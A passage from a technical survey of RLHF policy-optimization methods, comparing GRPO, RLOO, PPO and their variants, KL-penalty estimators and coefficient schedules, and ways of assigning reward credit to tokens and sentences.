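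This can magnify noise in a learned reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rewards of 2.9 and 3.1 imply only a 55% chance that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring response. If the reward model's typical error is around 0.1, the second group's ranking could be due entirely to noise. But the root mean square of GRPO's advantages is 1 in every group whose rewards differ at all, so the second prompt influences the policy about as much as the first. An exact-answer checker doesn't cause this problem in the same way, because a group of equally correct answers gets identical scores and therefore zero advantage.

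Dividing also has benefits. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so a learning rate chosen for one reward model is more likely to suit another. Dividing also counteracts the slow training that Razin and colleagues found when reward variance is low, which helps if the scores are compressed but accurate. And it limits the damage from extreme errors, since no advantage in a group of $G$ can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$. If the reward model mistakenly scored the last response in the first group 60 instead of 6, its GRPO advantage would rise only from 1.60 to 1.73, while its RLOO advantage would rise from 4 to 58.

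*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. One version of the algorithm first subtracts each group's mean. If the two groups above made up a whole batch, the first would get advantages of −1.51, −0.76, 0 and 2.27, and the second −0.08, 0, 0 and 0.08. The batch keeps its overall scale, but a prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores has little influence. Another version samples one response per prompt and uses the batch mean as its baseline. That allows more prompts per batch, but it has the same weakness as the moving average when a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts.

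Hu and colleagues also prove that GRPO's advantages are biased, but under their strict definition, even dividing every advantage by the same fixed number would usually count as bias. The more substantive problem is that a response's own reward enters the standard deviation, so an unusually good response increases the divisor and shrinks its own advantage. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, the weight on each point of reward difference can grow without bound. The advantage itself stays within the $\sqrt{G-1}$ limit, so it can't explode as they claim.

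### The case against PPO in *Back to Basics*

The main experimental case for dropping the critic in RLHF came from Ahmadian and colleagues in 2024. They trained Pythia-6.9B on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, and both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on HH, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. All the online methods used learned reward models. For 1,000 test prompts, GPT-4 compared the trained models' output with the reference summaries for TL;DR and the preferred responses for HH.

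| Method | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, HH (Pythia) | Win rate, HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, $k=4$ | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, $k=2$ | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 4 samples (RAFT) | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no ratio or clipping | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

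With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a difference between two methods is about two points, so the results for RLOO, RAFT and DPO on HH with Llama are too close to rank, but RLOO's lead over PPO is far too large to be due to chance.

But the PPO baseline looks faulty. On HH with Llama, its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO. The PPO model answered a question about why stretching too hard hurts with one short sentence, saying that it can cause soreness or injury. Yuan and colleagues also saw responses shrink rapidly when a critic started as a copy of the reward model. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO, but this probably did not matter, because every method ended up with the same rate, $10^{-6}$. Since that was the lowest rate they tried, a lower one might have helped PPO. The table is good evidence that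 RLOO works and is easy to tune, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

A second experiment varied $\lambda$. Lower values make PPO's advantages rely more on the critic's later predictions. On HH with Llama, training reward was highest at $\lambda=1$ and fell with each reduction, to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Ahmadian and colleagues conclude that the gradient was already stable enough and that lowering $\lambda$ only added bias. But a poorly trained critic would produce the same pattern. In Yuan and colleagues' math experiments, which used a pretrained critic and much longer responses, $\lambda=0.95$ clearly beat $\lambda=1$.

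Comparing REINFORCE with PPO at $\lambda=1$ is more informative because both avoid the critic's bias and differ mainly in their baselines. PPO uses a learned value for each token, while REINFORCE uses a single moving average. The moving average did at least as well in all three settings, so the critic was not useful even as a baseline.

PPO's clipping also mattered little, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it slightly improved the reward. These runs took only two gradient steps per batch, so the samples were never far off-policy. Clipping may still be needed with more steps per batch or with older samples.

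Ahmadian and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the reward model's scores. When the noise was large, RLOO's reward fell less than RAFT's, probably because one wrong ranking can make RAFT train only on a bad response. They did not include GRPO in the test, study over-optimization, or ask people to judge the results.

### Later changes to GRPO

GRPO became popular for reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, and its later variants mostly address problems seen there. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), from Liu and colleagues in 2025, removes two sources of bias. One is the division by the group's standard deviation. With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation is smallest when nearly all responses pass or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives those prompts extra weight. In a group of 16, GRPO gives a single correct answer an advantage of 3.87, but only 1 to each correct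 answer when half the group is correct. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.50. Lambert notes a drawback to removing the division, since rare successes on hard problems may be what the policy most needs to learn from.

The other bias concerns length and arises because standard GRPO averages the loss within each response before averaging across responses. Suppose two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, both have an advantage of −1. Each token's weight is −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so the update penalizes each token of the long answer less. Among correct answers, the same rule favors short ones. Dr. GRPO divides every response's total loss by the same constant, the maximum length, so the tokens in both wrong answers get equal weight.

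With both changes, Dr. GRPO's advantage is RLOO's multiplied by $(G-1)/G$. So at the first gradient step on a batch, when all the importance ratios are 1, the two methods make the same update up to a constant factor, apart from the KL term. The length correction doesn't depend on the type of reward, so it should also apply to RLHF. The case for not dividing by the standard deviation is arguably stronger with a learned reward, because learned rewards are noisy.

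DAPO corrects the length bias differently, dividing the summed loss by the total number of tokens in the batch, which gives every token equal weight. It also raises the upper clipping limit and discards prompts whose responses all pass or all fail, sampling others until the batch is full. The *VAPO* ablations support the higher limit and equal token weights, but they used PPO with a critic and verifiable rewards. With a learned reward, the filter would almost never discard a prompt, because responses rarely all receive exactly the same score. A team could instead discard groups whose reward spread is smaller than the reward model's typical error, which would address the noise that GRPO magnifies.

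Two other variants change the importance ratio. In GRPO, one token with an extreme ratio can dominate an update, or clipping can remove scattered tokens from a response while the rest still count. GSPO gives the whole response a single ratio:

$$\rho_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

If one token in a 100-token response becomes three times as likely and the others don't change, this ratio is only 1.01, and the whole response keeps its gradient. The exponent prevents enormous values in long responses, but it also makes $\rho_i$ different from the true importance ratio. If all 100 tokens become 5% more likely, the response becomes about 131 times as likely, yet GSPO's ratio is 1.05. A clip range taken from PPO would therefore rarely take effect.

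CISPO keeps token-level ratios but uses them as clipped weights:

$$\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}).$$

Here $\text{sg}$ (stop-gradient) means that backpropagation treats the weight as a constant. If a token with a positive advantage becomes three times as likely, GRPO drops its gradient, while CISPO keeps it with a weight of $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$. Capping the weight limits the noise from extreme ratios but introduces some bias.

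Both methods came from organizations training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and are prone to numerical problems. Lambert suggests that the methods may help most at that scale and says they are less studied and less beneficial in smaller academic experiments. CISPO also calls for caution because it collapsed in Qi and colleagues' stability test, which used verifiable rewards.

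### Comparisons with learned rewards

Few recent studies appear to compare these algorithms using a learned reward. Hu and colleagues ran one, training a Llama-3-8B SFT model on 20,000 prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 human preference pairs. They scored the results on a version of Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length (tokens) |
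|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus 1 greedy | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

RLOO scored about two points lower than GRPO, but it should have scored higher if GRPO's division by the spread did serious harm with learned rewards. Hu and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the gap may not be meaningful. They report that GRPO's KL divergence rose much faster than REINFORCE++'s and interpret this as reward hacking. The final scores don't support that interpretation, since the two methods tied. The two algorithms also apply the KL penalty differently, so the faster rise may be unrelated to how they normalize rewards.

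Hu and colleagues have stronger evidence for batch-wide division when rewards are verifiable. On math problems that require writing and running code, REINFORCE++ with the group mean subtracted averaged 24.1% across five benchmarks, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO with a critic. After training on only 30 problems from AIME 2024, GRPO solved 95% of them but none of the AIME 2025 problems on the first attempt, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% of the 2024 problems and 2.5% of the 2025 problems. With 16 attempts per problem, REINFORCE++ solved 40% of the 2025 problems and GRPO solved less than 1%. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, an independent project that compared the two kinds of division in ablations at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours and found dividing by the batch's spread slightly better.

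Qi and colleagues' comparison of GRPO with DPPO also used a learned reward, but it changed only the trust region, so it doesn't test the choice of baseline or the division by the spread. It trained a Gemma model on UltraFeedback prompts and a Qwen3 model on HH prompts. DPPO's raw AlpacaEval win rate of 79.9% with the Qwen3 model was slightly below its length-controlled rate, so long answers don't explain the high score. Neither this comparison nor Hu and colleagues' chat experiment included Dr. GRPO, DAPO, GSPO or CISPO.

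## Computing and tuning the KL penalty

The KL divergence from the reference policy is an average over every response the policy could write. Training code can't compute this average exactly, so it uses an estimate from the responses sampled for each batch. Developers use the estimate to see how far the policy has drifted, and the optimizer uses its gradient to limit that drift, but an estimator that gives the right value can still have the wrong gradient.

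### Three estimators

For a token $a$ that the policy samples in state $s$, let $w=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explained the estimators now known as k1, k2 and k3:

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w.$$

The simplest estimator of the KL divergence is $k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, the log ratio itself. The $k_3$ estimator adds the term $w-1$, where $w=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$. This term averages zero over the policy's samples because $\sum_a\pi\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}=1$, so adding it leaves the average estimate unchanged, and it usually reduces the noise.

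Suppose a response is a single token, either A or B. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives A 0.25 and B 0.75.

| | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| $k_2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is $0.5\log2+0.5\log\frac23\approx0.144$. Both $k_1$ and $k_3$ average exactly this, while the average of $k_2$ is about 12% too high. The standard deviation of $k_1$ is 0.55, compared with 0.05 for $k_3$. A KL divergence can't be negative, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the plain sampled estimate can be.

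The advantage of $k_3$ disappears when the two policies differ greatly. If a response is $e^6$ times less likely under the policy than under the reference, $k_1$ is −6, $k_2$ is 18 and $k_3$ is 396. Code therefore usually computes $k_3$ for each token and adds up the results. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution being scored. With samples from an older policy, the result is still positive but doesn't estimate the KL divergence in either direction.

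The KL can also be computed at each position of a sampled response by summing over the whole vocabulary, which removes the noise from sampling the next token. This requires storing a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce the memory by computing the sum exactly for only the most likely tokens (32 in their main runs) and estimating the rest by sampling.

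### Why the gradient can be wrong

The policy's parameters affect the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. They change the value of $k$ for each sample, and they change which samples the policy draws. The full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi].$$

InstructGPT put the penalty in the reward. Code treats $k$ as a fixed number there, so the update contains only the second term. GRPO popularized adding $k$ to the loss and backpropagating through it, which gives only the first term.

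*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the gradient that each estimator gives when it is added to the loss. The gradient of $k_1$ is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline drops out of the policy gradient, so adding $k_1$ to the loss adds noise and no penalty. Putting $k_1$ in the reward works correctly because the policy gradient then includes the other term of the KL gradient, $k_1\nabla\log\pi$, whose average is the whole KL gradient.

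For $k_3$, $\nabla w=-w\nabla\log\pi$, and so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[(1-w)\nabla\log\pi]=-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Tang and Munos call the swapped version "reverse" KL, but many other papers call it "forward". The gradient of $k_2$ is $k_1\nabla\log\pi$, which is correct on average even though the value of $k_2$ is not.

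In the one-token example, the correct gradient with respect to A's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is 0.275. The six combinations give:

| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.275 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| $k_3$ | 0.025 | 0.250 |

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty almost vanishes here, and it can even push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy's probability of A has risen to 0.99, so B has fallen from the reference's 0.75 to 0.01. When the policy samples B, $k_1$ is −4.3, a bonus that helps B recover, but $k_3$ is 70, a large penalty that makes B even rarer.

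With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference but leads to a different optimum from the intended one. In the earlier three-response example with $\beta=1$, the policy at the intended optimum gives C, the best response, 42% of the time. If each response is a single token, the optimum under the swapped divergence, computed with Tang and Munos' formula, gives C 65% of the time. Its KL from the reference is 1.33 instead of 0.68.

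The difference is larger for responses that the reference almost never produces. Shifting half of the policy's probability to a response that has probability 0.00001 under the reference gives a penalty of about 5.1 with the intended KL but only 0.7 with the swapped one. The swapped divergence depends mainly on how much probability the policy keeps on the reference's usual output, and hardly at all on how unlikely the new output is under the reference. This is a weakness when the reward is learned, because a learned reward is least reliable on such output.

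In longer responses, a token affects which tokens come later, so the full gradient weights it by the sum of its own log ratio and theirs. For log ratios of 0.4, −0.2 and 1.0, the first token's weight should be 1.2, but a token-by-token loss gives it 0.4. Putting $k_1$ in the reward includes the later terms because they are part of the return.

### What the choice does to training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four of these combinations in *A Comedy of Estimators*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with verifiable rewards, using RLOO, on-policy samples and $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

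| Configuration | Gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| $k_1$ in loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ in loss | Biased | Stable |

Llama was unstable with $k_1$ in the loss at three of the four values of $\beta$. When Qwen trained stably with this configuration, it performed about as well as with no penalty, as expected, because the penalty's gradient is zero on average.

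Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable configurations at $\beta=0.05$. Putting $k_1$ in the reward gave Qwen relative gains over the other configuration of 6% on math tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama's gains were 16% on math and 4% on science. In a shorter run at $\beta=0.1$, putting $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat putting $k_3$ in the loss alone.

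These comparisons held $\beta$ constant but not the resulting KL. Because the same $\beta$ can give penalties of different strength, part of the gain may come from a better effective strength. Tang and Munos instead compared rewards at equal KL, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on math with a verifiable reward and $\beta=0.001$. The correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss gave similar curves. Tang and Munos suggest that the two divergences nearly coincide when the policy stays close to the reference. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large KL, $k_3$ in the loss reduced the KL only slightly.

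Zhang and Ba disagree with Shah and colleagues, arguing that a token-level penalty in the loss suits reasoning better. Their reasons are that the reward is reliable and that a sequence-level penalty penalizes each token for the drift of every token after it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, a method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. But WARP is a separate algorithm, so the comparison changes more than the penalty. Shah and colleagues' experiment isolates the penalty better, although it limited responses to 1,024 tokens and so doesn't establish which placement works better for very long ones.

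Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) needed to estimate the KL for whole responses in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, because diffusion language models don't generate text from left to right and have no convenient token probabilities. Training on Sudoku with a verifiable reward was stable with $k_2$, collapsed with $k_1$ and stagnated with $k_3$. They attribute the stagnation to the exponential term in $k_3$.

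None of these studies used a learned reward. For RLHF, putting $k_1$ in the reward is the safest default because it matches the intended objective and because Stiennon and colleagues and InstructGPT used it. In the OpenRLHF library, developers can do this by selecting the $k_1$ estimator and leaving the KL-loss option off.

The correct gradients above also require samples from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that even $k_2$ in the loss has a biased gradient when an older policy generated the data. Zhang and Ba correct token-level estimates by multiplying them by the importance ratio. Applying the same correction to a whole response means multiplying many ratios together, which makes the estimate very noisy.

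### Choosing a coefficient or a target

The simplest choice is a fixed $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. But they found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made the models hard to compare. In a test with a known reward, their policies after two million samples were also well short of the best reward possible at their KL, and longer training closed most of the gap.

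For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

If the target is 6 and the measured KL is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips it to 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. At that maximum rate, doubling $\beta$ takes 35 updates, so the controller can't respond quickly to a sudden jump in KL.

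The targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive sentiment (a nat is the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). Over these 24-token continuations, 10 nats meant about 0.42 per token. The same target is much stricter for a 500-token answer, where it allows only 0.02 per token. With a fixed $\beta$, rising KL warns developers of growing pressure to leave the reference. A controller keeps the KL near its target, and $\beta$ rises instead, so developers should plot both.

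GRPO complicates the choice because it divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$ within each group. If the penalty is a separate loss term, its effective coefficient in the original reward units is $\beta\sigma$. In the earlier example of two prompts with four responses each, the penalty is therefore about 26 times weaker relative to reward for the prompt with nearly equal scores, where noise matters most. Subtracting the penalty from the reward before dividing keeps the balance between them the same for every group.

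### Moving the reference

A team can also replace the reference policy during training. The simplest way is a reset, which copies the current policy into the reference and brings the KL back to zero. The closed-form optimum shows what this does. If each stage reaches its optimum, every stage multiplies the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $m$ stages

$$\pi_m(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{m\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

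This is the optimum of a single stage with coefficient $\beta/m$. Five stages at $\beta=0.05$ therefore allow as much drift as one stage at 0.01, even though the measured KL looks small after each reset.

Zhang and Ba move the reference gradually, using an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{ema}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{ema}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

They recommend $\eta=0.99$ with an update every 10 training steps, so the reference reflects roughly the last thousand steps. This reference takes no more memory than a frozen one. Assuming that gradients change slowly, they find that stability requires the learning rate times $\beta$ to stay below a limit that depends on how sensitive the policy's output is to its parameters. A very large $\beta$ can therefore make training unstable.

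In the search experiment, which rewarded correct answers, replacing the frozen reference with the moving average raised GRPO's average score from 31.2% to 34.8%. Then replacing sampled $k_3$ with the estimate that sums over the most likely tokens raised it to 42.3%, a larger gain than the moving reference gave.

A moving reference limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can move in total. That works well when a reliable checker provides the reward. With a learned reward, the total distance from the SFT model matters because over-optimization grows with it. Zhang and Ba note that earlier alignment methods, including WARP, also used moving references. A team that uses one should still measure KL from the original SFT model.

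### Running without a penalty

Shah and colleagues cite two reasons from DAPO for dropping the penalty when rewards are verifiable. The policy can explore more freely, and training needs less memory without a reference model. Their own on-policy results support dropping it. Lower values of $\beta$ gave higher math scores in both stable configurations, and a 4-billion-parameter model did best with no penalty on a task of predicting what code would do.

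A small penalty can still stabilize training. In Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs, where responses came from policies several updates old, training was unstable without a penalty but stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. Zhang and Ba also needed a small positive $\beta$ to prevent collapse when training all of a model's parameters.

Dropping the penalty is riskier when the reward is learned, because the penalty also keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. A team could stop the run early instead, but it would need regular human comparisons to know when to stop. To track drift without keeping a reference model in memory during training, the team can save some responses and their log-probabilities at each checkpoint and score the responses later with the SFT model.

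## Assigning credit to tokens and to conversation turns

A reward model gives a 300-token answer one score, and a ten-turn conversation may get one rating at the end. Credit assignment means working out which tokens or turns were responsible for that score or rating. PPO uses a critic for this, while RLOO and GRPO normally give every token in a response the same advantage. Other methods give a finer signal by dividing up the existing score or adding information about parts of the text.

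### Shaping a reward without changing the goal

Extra rewards along the way can change what the policy learns to do. If every polite sentence earns a bonus, the best policy writes a great many polite sentences. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a kind of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. It uses a function $\Phi$, the potential, which assigns a number to each partial response, and it pays the policy for changes in that number:

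$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t).$$

Suppose a three-sentence response scores 2.0. The potential is 0.5 for the prompt alone, 1.5 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second, and zero once the response is complete. If each sentence is one step and $\gamma=1$, the shaped rewards are 1.0, −0.8 and 1.3. The negative reward shows that the second sentence did harm. The rewards add up to 1.5, which is the original score minus the prompt's potential. The intermediate potentials always cancel, so shaping lowers the total for every response to a prompt by the same amount, $\Phi(x)$. The best policy therefore stays the same, with or without a KL penalty.

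Shaping changes only how fast the policy learns. The temporal-difference error becomes

$$\delta_t=r_t+\big[V(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[V(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big],$$

which is what PPO would compute from unshaped rewards if its critic predicted $V+\Phi$. A good potential gives the critic a head start, and a perfect critic would gain nothing from it. Shaping also does nothing for RLOO or GRPO when they use the total reward of each response, because their baselines remove the constant.

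In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues ran a detoxification experiment that comes close to a pure test of shaping. They trained GPT-2 with PPO, using toxicity scores from Perspective, a detector fitted to human annotations. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant. The highest toxicity among four samples averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also produced more fluent text.

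### Human labels on spans

In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, workers marked irrelevant or repetitive spans, factual errors, and missing information in answers to factual questions. The researchers trained three reward models on these labels. The relevance model scores each sub-sentence, the factuality model scores each sentence, and the completeness model scores the whole answer. For comparison, the same workers ranked four answers to each question, which took about as long as the marking, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the rankings.

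For a T5-large policy, the factuality model classified 75% of sentences as correct before reinforcement learning, 78% after PPO training on rankings and 82% after PPO training on span labels. People found the span-trained answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. They preferred the span-trained answers overall in 30.5% of comparisons and the other answers in 24.5%, a difference of 12 comparisons that could easily be due to chance.

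The gain may come from asking narrower questions rather than from knowing where the errors are. Narrow questions were easier to answer consistently, which could help even if every reward were given at the end of the response. The ordinary reward model predicted only 57% of held-out preferences correctly, while the completeness model was right on 71% of its own comparisons.

Wu and colleagues also removed the reward models one at a time, and the results show how a policy can exploit a fine-grained reward. In the table, relevance and factuality are the shares of segments that the corresponding reward model classified as error-free.

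| Reward models in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 94 |

Each reward model kept the policy from exploiting another. Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the source passages, which nearly tripled the completeness score. Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly and made up facts.

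The relevance reward also has a loophole, because a policy that could reliably write acceptable sub-sentences would get more reward by writing more of them. It gives +1 for each acceptable sub-sentence and −1 for each faulty one, and a comma or semicolon is enough to start a new sub-sentence. In practice, about half of the sub-sentences counted as faulty, so the average reward for each was almost zero, and giving relevance more weight shortened the answers. Potential-based rewards don't have this loophole, because their total does not grow with the number of segments.

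### Dividing up the reward model's score

The reward model's attention weights provide token-level detail with less computation. They determine how much each earlier token contributes to the representation at the last position. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages these weights over the heads of the last layer and splits the score among the tokens in proportion. If a response scores 2.0 and its three tokens have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, they receive 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6. This adds almost no computation, but the policy and the reward model must share a tokenizer.

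The experiments used PPO with three ways of paying out the same total. The table gives the average reward during training.

| Task and policy | Paid at the end | Spread evenly | Split by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, 6-billion-parameter model | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, 7-billion-parameter model | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

A language-model judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention-based rewards to the ordinary PPO model 69% of the time. But spreading the reward evenly, regardless of which tokens mattered, produced about 86% of the gain in dialogue reward. When Chan and colleagues required the film reviews to be 140–160 tokens long, ordinary PPO often collapsed, while spreading the reward evenly remained stable. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from placing some reward near the early tokens, which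 a reward at the end reaches mainly through the critic.

Chan and colleagues present their method as potential-based shaping, but their proof has a gap because the potential includes the final score, which a partial response does not determine. The method leaves the total reward unchanged, but PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onward. If a score is spread evenly over 100 tokens, the last token gets credit for 1% of it, even if that token decided the whole outcome. Its KL penalty does not shrink to match, so late tokens are under relatively more pressure to stay near the reference model. The guarantee that the optimum is unchanged therefore doesn't apply to PPO's updates.

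Attention weights are also never negative, so a good sentence and a bad one in the same response get rewards of the same sign. *SCAR* (2025) calls attention a heuristic proxy and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding that segment, taken over every order in which the segments can be added, and it can be negative. Computing it requires scores for texts with segments missing, but reward models normally train on complete responses. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses a small network, trained alongside the policy, to divide a learned reward among sentences and then among tokens. The token shares within a sentence are non-negative and sum to one, so a good phrase and a bad one in the same sentence can't get rewards of opposite sign.

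### Token rewards from DPO

The closed-form optimum provides a better-founded token reward. Applied one token at a time, it gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ excludes the KL charge and $V^*$ is the best penalized return still available. The right-hand side is a shaped reward with $V^*$ as its potential. A model that DPO has trained on preference pairs approximates $\pi^*$, so its log ratios approximate an ideal shaped reward.

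*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) uses these log ratios in reinforced token optimization (RTO). RTO first trains a DPO model, then runs PPO with each token's reward set to its DPO log ratio minus the usual KL penalty. A separate 1-billion-parameter reward model adds a score at the end of each response, which helps prevent extremely long or short ones. The usefulness of this correction suggests that a policy can also exploit the DPO signal.

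They trained a Llama-3-8B SFT model on UltraFeedback and also tested several ways of distributing the reward. The table gives win rates, as judged by a language model, on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard (adjusted for style).

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, all reward paid at the end | 21.1 | 13.1 |
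| RTO, paid at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO, paid at each token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| PPO with DPO log ratios used only for shaping | 27.5 | 19.2 |

The three RTO rows have the same total reward, so the improvement from one to the next comes from the timing of that reward. In the last row, the log ratios cancel out of the total, leaving only the reward model's score. This version did about as well as full RTO, which suggests that the DPO model was useful mainly for identifying which tokens deserve credit. The comparison with ordinary PPO is harder to interpret because that baseline used a different, 8-billion-parameter reward model.

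RTO also matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues prove that token rewards can exponentially shorten the search for the best response. However, they assume that the learner has exact token rewards derived from an optimal policy, while preference data provide only estimates of those rewards.

### Coarser actions and extra rollouts

Grouping tokens into larger actions reduces the number of steps between a token and the final reward. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) treats a run of tokens, usually five, as one action with a single value and a single advantage. A final reward 100 tokens away is then 20 steps away, which raises its direct weight from 0.6% to 36% at $\lambda=0.95$. Grouping also affects clipping, because an action's importance ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If five tokens each become 5% more likely, the action's ratio is 1.28, which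 is outside the common clipping range.

All the chat and summarization runs used learned rewards. On Reddit summaries, the reward score rose from 0.84 to 1.41 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 1.90 to 2.47 for a 7-billion-parameter one, and training reached PPO's level 1.7 to 2 times as fast. People preferred the new summaries to PPO's in 74% and 69% of cases. On dialogue, they preferred the new responses in only 52% and 56% of cases, which is indistinguishable from a tie with 50 examples per comparison.

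The highest reward score on summaries came from treating the whole response as one action, which assigns no credit within the response. GPT-4 rated summaries highest with groups of five tokens, and on dialogue groups of ten scored best. RTO improved on PPO with finer rewards rather than coarser actions, but both changes help PPO in the same way, by bringing the reward closer to the decisions that need it. The comparisons with ordinary PPO may therefore reflect a weak critic more than the value of knowing which tokens mattered. Neither Chan and colleagues' comparison nor Zhong and colleagues' main one includes RLOO, in which the reward signal does not decay with distance.

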